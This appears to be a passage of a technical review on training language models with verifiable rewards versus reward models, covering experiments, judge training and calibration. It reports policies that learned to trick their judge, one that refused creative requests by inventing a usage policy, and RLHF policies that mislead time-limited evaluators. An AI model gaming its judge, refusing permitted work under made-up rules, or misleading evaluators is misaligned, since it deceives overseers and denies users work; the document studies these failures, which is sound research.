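- If tasks differ greatly in answer length or checking time, train in stages and repeat all the benchmarks after each one. Keeping some earlier prompts in later batches is a sensible precaution, especially when a long preference stage follows mathematics.

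## Testing whether verifiable rewards help on open-ended tasks

A developer who combines a verifier with a reward model may hope that the verifier also helps with tasks it cannot check. Comparing a policy trained on mathematics using a verifier with one trained on conversations using a reward model doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because the policies differ in their training prompts as well as their rewards. If the second policy gives better advice, either difference could be the reason.

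### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues changed one of these at a time. Every run in their main experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Each single-stage run used 5,000 prompts, the same PPO settings and 60 rounds of updates, and took about three hours on eight GPUs.

The prompts came from three pools. The first contained competition mathematics problems. The second, called Web, contained questions from many subjects, mostly in science and engineering, with reference answers. The third contained open-ended chat requests, of which 4.4% concerned mathematics or statistics. A rule-based checker scored answers to the mathematics problems, and a small model trained as a verifier scored answers to the Web questions. A scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, could score answers in all three pools.

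Each cell in the table lists the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard. A language model, Qwen2-72B, judged both. The base model scored 4.3 and 26.5.

| Prompts | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9 / 64.2 | 34.3 / 65.8 |
| Web questions | 35.1 / 65.9 | 47.8 / 73.7 |
| Chat | not possible | 61.2 / 79.4 |

The best policy scores 31.3 points higher on AlpacaEval than the policy trained on mathematics with a verifier. Changing only the reward accounts for 4.4 of those points, and changing the prompts from mathematics to chat accounts for the other 26.9. On the Web questions, the reward model adds 12.7 points, perhaps because their answers can differ in more than the final result.

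Yin and colleagues conclude that large gains on open-ended tasks require a reward model. This is true in practice because no verifier could score the chat prompts. But the reward model added little when it scored only mathematics, so the verifier's main limitation was that it restricted training to prompts with reference answers.

Training on mathematics with a verifier and training on chat with a reward model gave similar results in mathematics. Both raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to just under 80. The model trained with the verifier did slightly better on the harder AIME problems, scoring 14.3 against 11.7.

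The verifier improved the policy's responses to open-ended requests mostly in the first five passes through the mathematics prompts. The policy's AlpacaEval score was 3.0 after 1 pass, 27.2 after 5, 29.7 after 10 and 29.9 after 15. The policy trained on chat scored 7.9, 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2 after the same numbers of passes. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with the Web verifier on far more data (230,000 prompts), scored only 30.3. A policy trained with the reward model scored 34.8 with only 1,000 chat prompts and a quarter of the updates.

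Verifiable rewards therefore improved open-ended quality, but it plateaued early, far below the level reached by training with a reward model on chat prompts. The plateau is clearest for mathematics, but the policy trained on Web questions with a verifier was still improving slowly, from 31.2 to 35.1 over the last five passes.

### Mixing the rewards and changing their order

Yin and colleagues also trained policies on both kinds of prompt, either in one run or in two stages.

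| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with the verifier, half chat with the reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics with the verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web questions with the verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
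| Chat, then mathematics with the verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then Web questions with the verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

In the runs split evenly between mathematics and chat, using the verifier for the mathematics raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the verifier's effect, because when a run used both rewards, the team also divided the reward model's scores by 20, which changed the reward for the chat half.

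The 2,500 checked mathematics problems seem to have added little to open-ended quality. The run that combined them with 2,500 chat prompts scored 46.5 on AlpacaEval, while a run on 3,000 chat prompts alone scored 46.4 with half as many updates.

All four two-stage runs scored lower than the chat-only run on AlpacaEval despite having twice as much training, though three of them scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard. The results differ enough between benchmarks that a gap of a few points on either one is weak evidence. For example, the chat-only run's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose 16 points in its last five passes, while its uncorrected win rate rose only 10.

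A late chat stage raised the MATH500 score from 79.8 to 83.2 in this experiment, but in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment it erased all the policy's gains in mathematics. The two experiments used different starting models, reward models and algorithms, so neither result settles which order of stages is best.

### Other starting models and another judge

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on about 6,000 example answers, producing one version that reasons in writing before it answers and another that answers directly. They then trained each version for 120 steps with GRPO on mathematics with a verifier, on chat with a reward model, or on both.

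The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores from both studies. They used different judges, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Starting model | Before | Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, answers directly | 26.8 | 25.3 | 46.7 |
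| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, reasons first | 29.7 | 28.5 | 52.3 |

The reward model helped every model, but the verifier greatly helped only the two base models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, gained 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. Bhaskar and colleagues' two versions each lost about a point, although the verifier had raised their MATH-500 scores from 13.0 to 21.5 and from 18.8 to 24.7.

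A model that already answers requests competently may gain little from training on mathematics with checkable answers. But the model family could also explain the difference, because both Qwen models in the table were base models and all the Llama models had received further training. Bhaskar and colleagues also report that a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on mathematics scored 35.4, compared with 4.5 for the base model and 54.0 for the base model trained on chat with a reward model. Applying Yin and colleagues' recipe to a Qwen model that already has assistant training would help separate the two explanations.

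Bhaskar and colleagues focused on written reasoning, which RLVR had made popular for mathematics. Reasoning also improved chat when a reward model supplied the reward, raising the AlpacaEval score from 46.7 to 52.3. In a small blind test, people preferred the reasoning policy's answer to the direct policy's on 62% of 50 prompts, though this lead could be due to chance. Developers may therefore be able to train chat models to reason, as RLVR does for mathematics, without using verifiable rewards.

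Language models produced the open-ended scores in both studies. Yin and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It scored the policy trained on mathematics with a verifier at 8.9 on AlpacaEval and the policy trained on chat at 21.9, which narrowed the chat policy's lead from 31 points to 13. These scores support the reward model's lead, but they can't confirm the verifier's improvement from 4.3 to 29.9 because Gemini did not judge the base model.

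The reward model's lead may also be larger when a language model judges the answers than when a person does. Bhaskar and colleagues counted answers containing self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response". After training with the reward model, the share of such answers rose by 22 percentage points for the reasoning policy and 11 for the direct one. However, length and formatting explain little of the lead in Yin and colleagues' study. When they adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for both, the chat policy still won 77.0% of comparisons and the mathematics policy 62.8%.

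### What the early gain may consist of

The base model scores low partly because it often fails to end its answers. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of its answers reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% for the policy trained on mathematics with a verifier. A solution that never reaches a final answer receives no reward, so mathematics training teaches a policy to finish its answers, which helps with any request. A policy needs to learn this only once, which would explain both the plateau and the small gains for models with assistant training.

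Learning to finish its answers is probably not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on 5,000 example conversations, which should teach it to answer and stop, and its AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6. However, its MATH500 score also fell by 25 points, so the examples may simply have been poor.

Some of the gain may not depend on correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the correct reward with increasingly useless ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

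| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| 1 for a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| 1 or 0 by coin toss | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the useless rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, correct rewards were clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

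Shao and colleagues attribute the coin-toss result to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO and PPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, further rewards for it have no effect, but penalties still do. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the reverse holds. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, so clipping can block penalties for it but never rewards. For a rare token, clipping can block either. Therefore, even with random rewards, training tends to strengthen what the model already does often.

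For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python in its working without running it. About 65% of its answers included code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. However, if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, moving to 100% code would have raised the overall score only from 49.4% to 60.9%. This is little more than half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must also have improved.

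Other researchers have proposed different causes. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that useless rewards make Qwen models retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are and provides little useful information.

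In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with rewards assigned by coin toss. The result depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers conclude that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and that random updates can then reinforce it. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of reward.

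Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many reported gains, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, are measured from baselines that are too low. They argue that to show reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform the original model prompted with a few worked examples. The same objection applies to Yin and colleagues, who measure the verifier's gain from an AlpacaEval score of 4.3.

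The verifier may still have contributed to open-ended quality. The experiments with random rewards measured mathematics, and Qwen3-4B-Base is a different model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But Yin and colleagues did not test random rewards, and their algorithm also uses clipping. One more run, with rewards for the mathematics prompts decided by coin toss, would take about three hours on the same machine and show how much of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 depends on checking the answers.

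### What the reward model already knows about correctness

In mathematics, the policy trained on chat almost matched the one trained with the verifier, although the chat policy's reward model was given no reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already capture much of what makes an answer correct. If so, their experiment does not compare a reward based on correctness with one that ignores it.

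Reward models vary widely in how well they tell correct mathematics solutions from incorrect ones. Whitehouse and colleagues collect accuracy figures for pairs of solutions to competition problems. A 27-billion-parameter scalar model from DeepSeek was right 73.2% of the time, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a model of the same size, was right 46.2% of the time, worse than guessing. Dokmeci and colleagues found that the original version of the Skywork model scored a wrong solution above the reference solution in more than 12% of cases on school mathematics, and that its successor did much better. Pukdee and colleagues found that their reward model's scores for correct and incorrect school mathematics answers overlapped substantially, and they had to discard many pairs before they could use the scores.

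The reward model's strength also matters for chat, where only a good reward model outperforms a verifier by a wide margin. When Yin and colleagues tried two smaller reward models, the resulting policies scored 54.0 and 53.5 on AlpacaEval, still well above any verifier run. But all three of their reward models had been trained on the same preference data, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues tried more varied ones. For the policy that answers directly, Skywork-Reward-V2 raised the AlpacaEval score from 26.8 to 47.8, while the older ArmoRM raised it only to 30.9. On WildBench, another set of real requests, ArmoRM left the policy's score almost unchanged.

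Some of the quality of good reward models may come from checked answers. Public preference collections often include mathematics and code. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a collection of 80,000 pairs from Skywork's developers that covers chat, safety, mathematics and code. Its creators used both rule-based filters and human checks. If correctness labels helped Skywork-Reward-V2 judge chat well, Yin and colleagues' best policy benefited from them indirectly. In that case, their study would understate the value of checkable answers, because it measures only the benefit of using them to reward the policy. They trained no reward models, so we cannot tell from their results whether this happened.

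### Critics trained on test results

There is much less evidence on whether checked answers improve the judge. J1 trained its judges on mathematics and chat together, so its uneven gains cannot settle the question.

Some skill carries over between checkable subjects. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes small models trained to pick the best of several solutions. Training on mathematics also made them better at picking programs, while training on programs helped little with mathematics. The paper attributes the difference partly to tests being a noisier guide to correctness than mathematics checkers. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models that solved more problems also judged outcomes more accurately, with a correlation of 0.63. A policy that RLVR improves may therefore become a better judge of the same kind of problem, but neither result involves people's preferences.

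The most direct test of a judge outside checkable tasks comes from software. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a coding agent's work would succeed. Code succeeds on a benchmark if it passes the tests, but in real use a developer may still reject it because it is hard to maintain or solves the wrong problem.

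The team used data from OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. They divided 38,241 real conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent says it has finished. Their two indirect measures of success were whether the project accepted the pull request (the set of changes the agent had worked on) and *code survival*, the share of the lines the agent wrote in a segment that remained in the final accepted version. Only 6% of segments had a label for pull request acceptance, and only 4% had one for code survival.

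To use the unlabelled segments, the team had OpenAI's o3 label each one for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or signs of frustration in the user's next message. A 4-billion-parameter critic then learned to predict these features as well as success. For comparison, they also trained a critic on 4,238 benchmark attempts and no real sessions.

The next table shows how well each critic separated successes from failures in real sessions. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.50. The last column shows how often the critic chose a working repair from eight attempts at a SWE-bench Verified task, counting only the 148 tasks where some attempts worked and others failed.

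| Critic | Pull request accepted (AUC) | Code survived (AUC) | Working repair chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 | 45.6 |
| Real sessions added, survival labels only | – | 0.65 | 63.6 |
| Real sessions added, survival labels and features | – | 0.69 | 73.8 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9 |

The critic trained on test results predicted which code people kept no better than chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests is a poor guide to success in real use. Their analysis of the features supports this. On benchmarks, incomplete work or insufficient testing lowered the success rate by 15 to 21 percentage points, but in real sessions the same faults had weaker and less consistent effects. One of the clearer warning signs in real sessions was a user asking the agent to undo its work, which cannot happen on a benchmark with a single request.

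But the last column shows that this critic also failed at the kind of task it was trained on, where tests define success. It chose working repairs less often than random selection did. It may have been a bad critic because it had too few examples to learn from. Its choices from four attempts were 3.9 points better than random when all the attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 8.8 points worse when they all came from Claude Opus 4.5. It had probably learned to favor surface habits that go with success in some agents but not in others. A critic trained on 150,000 benchmark attempts might have done better on real sessions.

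Real outcomes are also hard to predict. One critic had the real sessions and the features but was trained to predict the exact share of surviving code, and its AUC was only 0.51. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a modest set of test results to train a judge of real work, but weaker evidence that no amount of checked data would help.

### The missing experiment

To test whether checked answers improve a general judge, researchers would have to train judges that differ only in their data. The simplest version needs three judges with the same starting model, training method and number of pairs. One would be trained on human preferences, one on verified pairs, and one on both. Two more judges would make the result much easier to interpret.

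| Judge | Human preference pairs | Verified pairs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 20,000 | 0 | The usual method |
| Verified only | 0 | 20,000 | Whether skill at judging correctness carries over by itself |
| Both, same total | 10,000 | 10,000 | Whether verified pairs can replace human ones |
| Both, added | 20,000 | 20,000 | Whether verified pairs add anything to human ones |
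| Both, labels shuffled | 20,000 | 20,000 with random labels | Whether the correctness labels matter |

The third judge could do worse than the first even if verified pairs are useful, because it trains on only half as many human pairs. The fourth avoids this problem but trains on more data, and the fifth shows whether any improvement comes from the labels or just from more training on mathematics. Earlier results with random rewards make this control essential, particularly for Qwen models. The untrained starting model should be tested in the same way, since a judge trained on verified pairs may score well only because the starting model could already judge.

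The test should use human preferences from a different dataset than the training preferences, on prompts with no checkable answer. That rules out benchmarks such as JudgeBench, whose labels are based on correctness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists two benchmarks labeled by human majority vote, HelpSteer3 and SCAN-HPD, the second of which includes writing and role-play. Results for factual questions and for matters of taste should appear separately, because a judge might improve only on the factual questions.

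The test set has to be large because the effect may be small. If two judges disagree on 20% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.45 points with 10,000 pairs and 1 point with 2,000. The accuracy of J1's larger judges on people's votes improved by less than half a point, so 2,000 pairs would be too few to detect a change of that size.

Each judge should then supply the reward for training the same policy on the same chat prompts. Measuring the judges' accuracy is not enough, since in RLLM a judge that was 10 points more accurate did not train a better policy. The test can follow Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges, in which the strong model that labelled the judges' roughly 164,000 training examples also scored the finished policies. Using one model for both keeps the standard the same and needs no human labels.

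People should judge the final comparison. When a model judged creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, one of Liu and colleagues' policies won about 90% of them by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade the requests, and declaring the refusal appropriate. About 800 blind comparisons by people would usually be enough to detect a policy that wins 55% of the time. At least one starting policy should be a model from outside the Qwen family that already works as an assistant, so that learning to finish an answer is not mistaken for better writing.

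Nobody appears to have published this experiment in full. Developers usually pool data from different domains. *RightDiff* draws its 109,000 pairs from collections of chat, mathematics and code, and Xu and colleagues train TIR-Judge on reasoning, code and safety together. Paul and colleagues come closer, since they trained one of their Themis models on correctness pairs alone, but they tested only on code.

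*S2J* (2025) is a convenient starting point because it trains a 7-billion-parameter judge on only 20,000 examples and reports results on the two halves of PPE separately. Some of the examples are built from questions with verifiable answers and others from HelpSteer3's human preferences, so researchers could train a separate judge on each kind. They would first have to remove Skywork-Reward-V2, which *S2J* uses as an auxiliary reward model during training, because it would give the verified-only judge indirect access to preference data.

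Training the judges would take fairly little compute at this size. The policy runs would take more, since Liu and colleagues needed about 120 hours on 64 GPUs for each full run with a reasoning judge. Researchers could test the judges on human preferences first, then use only the most informative ones as rewards. The first stage alone would show whether checked answers help a judge agree with people, which no existing experiment has tested in isolation.

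## Recognising and correcting distortion between the two signals

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer who uses both kinds of reward has to look for damage in the training run. Mislabelled pairs, gaps in a rubric and mismatched reward scales can look like a conflict between the two rewards, so they are worth ruling out first. That leaves four deeper possible causes: a judge may give correctness too much weight, a preference reward may give it too little, a policy may learn to exploit its judge, or cheating learned on checkable tasks may spread to other behaviour.

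### Judges that overweight correctness

A judge trained on correct and incorrect answers learns whatever separates the two groups, which can include hedging. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a mathematics problem and hedges in 200 of them, mostly when the solution is going badly. It is right in 30% of the hedged attempts and 70% of the others. A developer pairs correct attempts with incorrect ones. Among the pairs in which only one answer hedges, the confident answer is preferred 84% of the time. Every label is accurate, yet a judge trained on these pairs would learn to mark hedging down. If it later compares two replies to someone thinking of leaving a job, it may favour the one that sounds certain. Tact hardly varies between correct and incorrect solutions, so the training doesn't teach the judge to value it.

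Distortion shows when a judge gets better at ranking checked pairs but not at predicting which of two equally correct answers people prefer. A developer can also test for the bias directly by adding an appropriate caveat to some answers, or softening an abrupt sentence, and checking whether the scores fall.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) comes closest to a direct test, with a new benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in a pair are grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length, and at least two of three trained annotators agreed on which was better. The table shows how often five of the tested reward models matched the annotators' preference.

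| Reward model | Chinese (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 53.5 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (general preferences) | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (general preferences) | 55.6 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (judge) | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (judge) | 73.3 | 81.8 |

The mathematics model did little better than guessing, but so did one of the general models, so training on mathematics may not be the cause. The mathematics model's English scores are also doubtful because they match another model's in seven of the eight genres and on average, which suggests a copying error.

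The comparison between the two judges in the last rows is more suggestive. They share a training method and a size, but the weaker one started from a model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia suspect that judges built on reasoning models concentrate on correctness, and the weaker judge's lower scores fit that suspicion. The starting models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm it. Nobody seems to have measured a model's judgement of tone or tact before and after training it on checked answers.

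A sensible precaution is to include pairs in which both answers are correct but people preferred one. Naming the criterion in the prompt, as the Themis models do, also lets a judge learn about correctness without treating it as the only measure of quality.

### What policies lose when only correctness counts

There is far more evidence about policies, which can lose three things after RLVR: attention to instructions, willingness to admit ignorance, and realistic confidence.

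*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measures the first with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with added instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. GRPO training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of problems on which it followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. A small extra reward for using the expected reasoning format raised that share to 14.5% but reduced the gain in mathematics by 3.6 points. In three other models, the share fell by between 0.5 and 1.9 points, which could be chance with 420 problems.

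The reward may not be the main cause. Training the same 7-billion-parameter model to imitate long solutions, with no reward, lowered the share further, to 7.9%. Answer length seems to matter a good deal. When Fu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with answers capped at about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions slightly better than before (19.1% against 17.1%) but got worse at mathematics. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, it got better at mathematics but followed instructions less often (14.3%). *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also found that asking a model to reason before it answers can make it follow instructions less well, even without further training.

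Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Mathematics training does not always weaken instruction-following. In Nemotron-Cascade, where a stage of instruction training came just before the mathematics stage, the IFEval score rose slightly during mathematics training.

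The second loss follows from the reward. A verifier gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four models on unsolvable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one such set before training on ordinary mathematics problems and 8% afterwards.

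They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. The same model now declined 85% of the set, while its accuracy on school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, which the training had not covered, instead of 9%. However, all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also began to decline factual questions it could have answered. About 13% of the altered training problems that the team checked were not properly unanswerable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set.

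The remedy is still a verifiable reward. A program can check whether a policy admitted ignorance on a problem known to be unanswerable, so the fault lay in the choice of problems, not in the checking. The same problems could supply a judge with training pairs in which admitting ignorance is the preferred answer, which would counter the bias against hedging.

The third loss concerns *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the policy state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and trained it with the reward

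r = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chances. A policy that is right half the time earns 0.25 on average if it says 50%, and nothing if it says 100%. Under the ordinary reward it would earn 0.5 either way.

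With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, the honest 50% answer would earn −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The policy would therefore earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

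| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLVR improved calibration on HotpotQA because the answers became more accurate. The remaining error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy is what a model would get by reporting complete certainty on every answer. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

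In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through GRPO training on mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident. They also found that RLCR lowered accuracy, whereas Damani and colleagues had seen almost no loss. The two teams used different models and problems, which may explain the disagreement.

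Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, updates that make it more accurate also make it more confident, while calibration requires less confidence. A single combined reward therefore pushes the same parameters in opposite directions. Their method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. The confidence target also takes account of the success rate across the whole group of attempts. If two of eight succeed, 25% is a steadier target than the 0 or 1 of a single attempt. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced the calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

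None of these experiments trained a judge. Even if a policy stops admitting doubt, a separate judge might not undervalue such admissions. The connection is closer when the same network both answers and judges, as in DeepSeek-V4, because updates that make its answers overconfident also change the parameters that produce its verdicts.

### Preference rewards that harm correctness

People often can't check an answer in the time they have, so they judge it by whether it looks right. A reward model trained on their choices learns to reward length, confident phrasing and neat formatting, which a policy can produce more easily than correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that after RLHF, a policy's answers convinced time-limited evaluators more often without being correct more often.

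The sign of distortion is a preference reward that rises while the verifier's pass rate on checkable prompts falls. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat-only run, which lost 12 points on MATH500, is a clear case. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a more recent one, in which the policy was trained against a judge of helpfulness and the result was left out of the released model. The judge saw only the final answer, so its score did not constrain the length of the hidden reasoning, which drifted. A length bonus drove the reasoning to zero. A target that penalised both too much and too little reasoning still shortened it by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. When the task required English, the share of the policy's answers in the right script also fell, from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because it copied the Indian-language source.

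Part of the apparent damage in that project came from how the answers were scored. The original model answered some questions with a bare phrase, and the judge-trained version put the same phrase in a sentence. Benchmarks that count overlapping words scored the sentence lower, even when it was just as correct. Before attributing a drop in scores to the reward model, a developer should regrade a sample with a checker that ignores wording.

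Mixing verifiable rewards back in did not fix the Indic policy, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues kept nearly all their gains in mathematics by mixing the two kinds of prompt in every batch. The projects differed in too many ways to say why only one succeeded, but mixing evidently does not always work. When the reward leaves the reasoning unscored, training may also need a direct limit on how far the reasoning can change, such as a KL penalty that covers it.

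Problems with known answers can reveal a reward model's bias toward longer answers. A developer can measure how often the model scores a wrong answer above a right one when the wrong answer is shorter, and again when it is longer. If the rate is 10% in the first case and 35% in the second, the model is rewarding length. Adding training pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and more polished than the right one would correct the bias, at least on checkable subjects.

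Judges that write out their reasoning can have the same bias, and the reasoning can make it harder to detect. *R-Align* (2026) uses the term *spurious correctness* for a right verdict justified by unsound reasoning. For example, a judge may choose the better of two answers because it is longer, then describe it as more accurate. Benchmark accuracy cannot reveal this, so evaluation has to cover the reasons as well as the verdicts. StepFun's MetaRM automates this check during training.

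### Policies that exploit their judge

Even a judge with no obvious bias makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning trains a model to exploit the ones that raise its reward. In the most detailed recent study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, Liu and colleagues compared judges that reason with judges that don't. To have a fixed standard, they treated a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the gold-standard judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores.

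The judges without reasoning simply imitated the scores. Most of the reasoning judges first imitated the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO, with the reward

r = 1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² / 81.

A judge that gave 6 where the gold-standard judge gave 9 earned 0.89. The finished judges then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The next table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, and the gold-standard judge's evaluation of the resulting policies.

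| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Imitated scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | Imitated scores | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Imitated reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High |
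| 8B, reasoning | Imitated reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High |

All the policies eventually earned nearly the highest possible scores from the judges that trained them. When those judges did not reason, the policies' scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

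Agreement on the fixed test predicted the outcome poorly. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point on it but led to opposite results. The reinforcement-learning-only rows are the most relevant to checkable rewards, because those judges learned only from a verifiable reward on their verdicts, much as J1 did. They offered no more protection than the judges that did not reason. Imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning did help. Longer reasoning also helped, as 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote about 1,000 tokens gave better results than those that wrote 200 or 43.

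The last two judges were less successful than they seemed. The policies' gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of these policies and found that it had learned to trick the gold-standard judge into giving it high scores. Warning the judge about the trick in its instructions did not help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, and it explains that policy's win rate of about 90% in creative writing on Arena-Hard. A related policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, nearly matched OpenAI's o3 on the benchmark's hard prompts.

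The usual warning sign, a gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, appeared with the judges that did not reason and with those trained by reinforcement learning alone. It did not appear with the last two judges in the table, because they made the same mistake as the gold-standard judge whose reasoning they had imitated. A sudden late jump in every judge's scores, or a small policy that rivals much larger models, is therefore a reason for people to read the answers. Stronger judges are still worth using, since they exposed most of the undeserved credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, but their approval doesn't prove that an answer deserves its score.

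A theoretical result from Moya and colleagues helps explain why penalties and closer monitoring may not be enough. They prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. A KL penalty is such a correction, since it uses only the policy and the reward. Their proof concerns verifiers that pass or fail an answer, but the reasoning seems to extend to judges, because a record of high scores does not show which were deserved.

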